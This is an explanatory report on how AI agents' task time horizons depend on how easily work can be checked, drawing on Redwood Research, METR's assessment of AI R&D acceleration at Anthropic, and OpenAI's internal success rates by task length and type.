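How easily someone can check the work may matter more than how long the task is. Redwood Research estimated that the agents of March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's test, while Redwood Research had expected only a fourfold difference. It thinks the horizon at 90% reliability is far shorter.

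Agents do better on tasks that are easy to check, for two reasons. During training, developers can automatically grade huge numbers of attempts. While working, the agent can write its own tests and revise the program until it passes them, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result. Redwood Research thinks the second benefit is larger. It sees a much bigger gap in performance between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only developers can check than between developer-checkable tasks and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

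In the assessment, agents worked on two software projects estimated to take a person 3 to 30 years. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a difficult AI research task that was also easy to check, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding promising ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. Easy checking is therefore not enough for agents to do well on a task that depends on new ideas.

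Differences in how soon feedback arrives complicate any comparison between short and long tasks. An agent that runs tests every few minutes on a year-long software project gets feedback throughout, so training on that project could have a short effective horizon. Someone who compares it with a slightly shorter project that nobody can judge until the end might conclude that AI improves faster on longer tasks, when the difference comes from earlier feedback.

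METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result shows how fast the compute needed for training is falling, and a METR researcher expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

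METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also examined well-specified tasks. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff concluded that the company's models were probably improving on these tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, whose scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

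Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If that is right, Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that compute alone drives research may no longer hold. But converting the increase in index scores into a halving time, as the Rosetta Stone paper did with its own scale, would require each model's training compute, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

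OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides figures for both the length and the type of task. It estimates how often agents completed research tasks inside the company without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by length:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
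| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Whether agents improved faster on the longer tasks depends on the measure. Their success rate rose by 22 percentage points on the longer tasks and 23 on the shorter ones, but in relative terms it grew 2.7-fold on the longer tasks and only doubled on the shorter ones. The figures don't show how much training compute either improvement took.

The type of task made a bigger difference than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. That is a gap of 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two lengths in October. Ease of checking doesn't obviously explain the gap, since programmers can usually test code. Some of the code may need expensive tests on many chips, or the two types of task may differ in length or in how much knowledge of the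 company's systems they require.

Ordinary work inside AI companies has proved harder for agents than METR's test. In March, Redwood Research estimated that the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks was about a third to a half of the horizon on METR's test, and saw no rapid change in that ratio. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculated that METR-style estimates at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and argued that the gap was growing. Naam used a higher success rate than Redwood and inferred METR horizons from other benchmark scores, so the two results don't show how much the gap grew between March and November.
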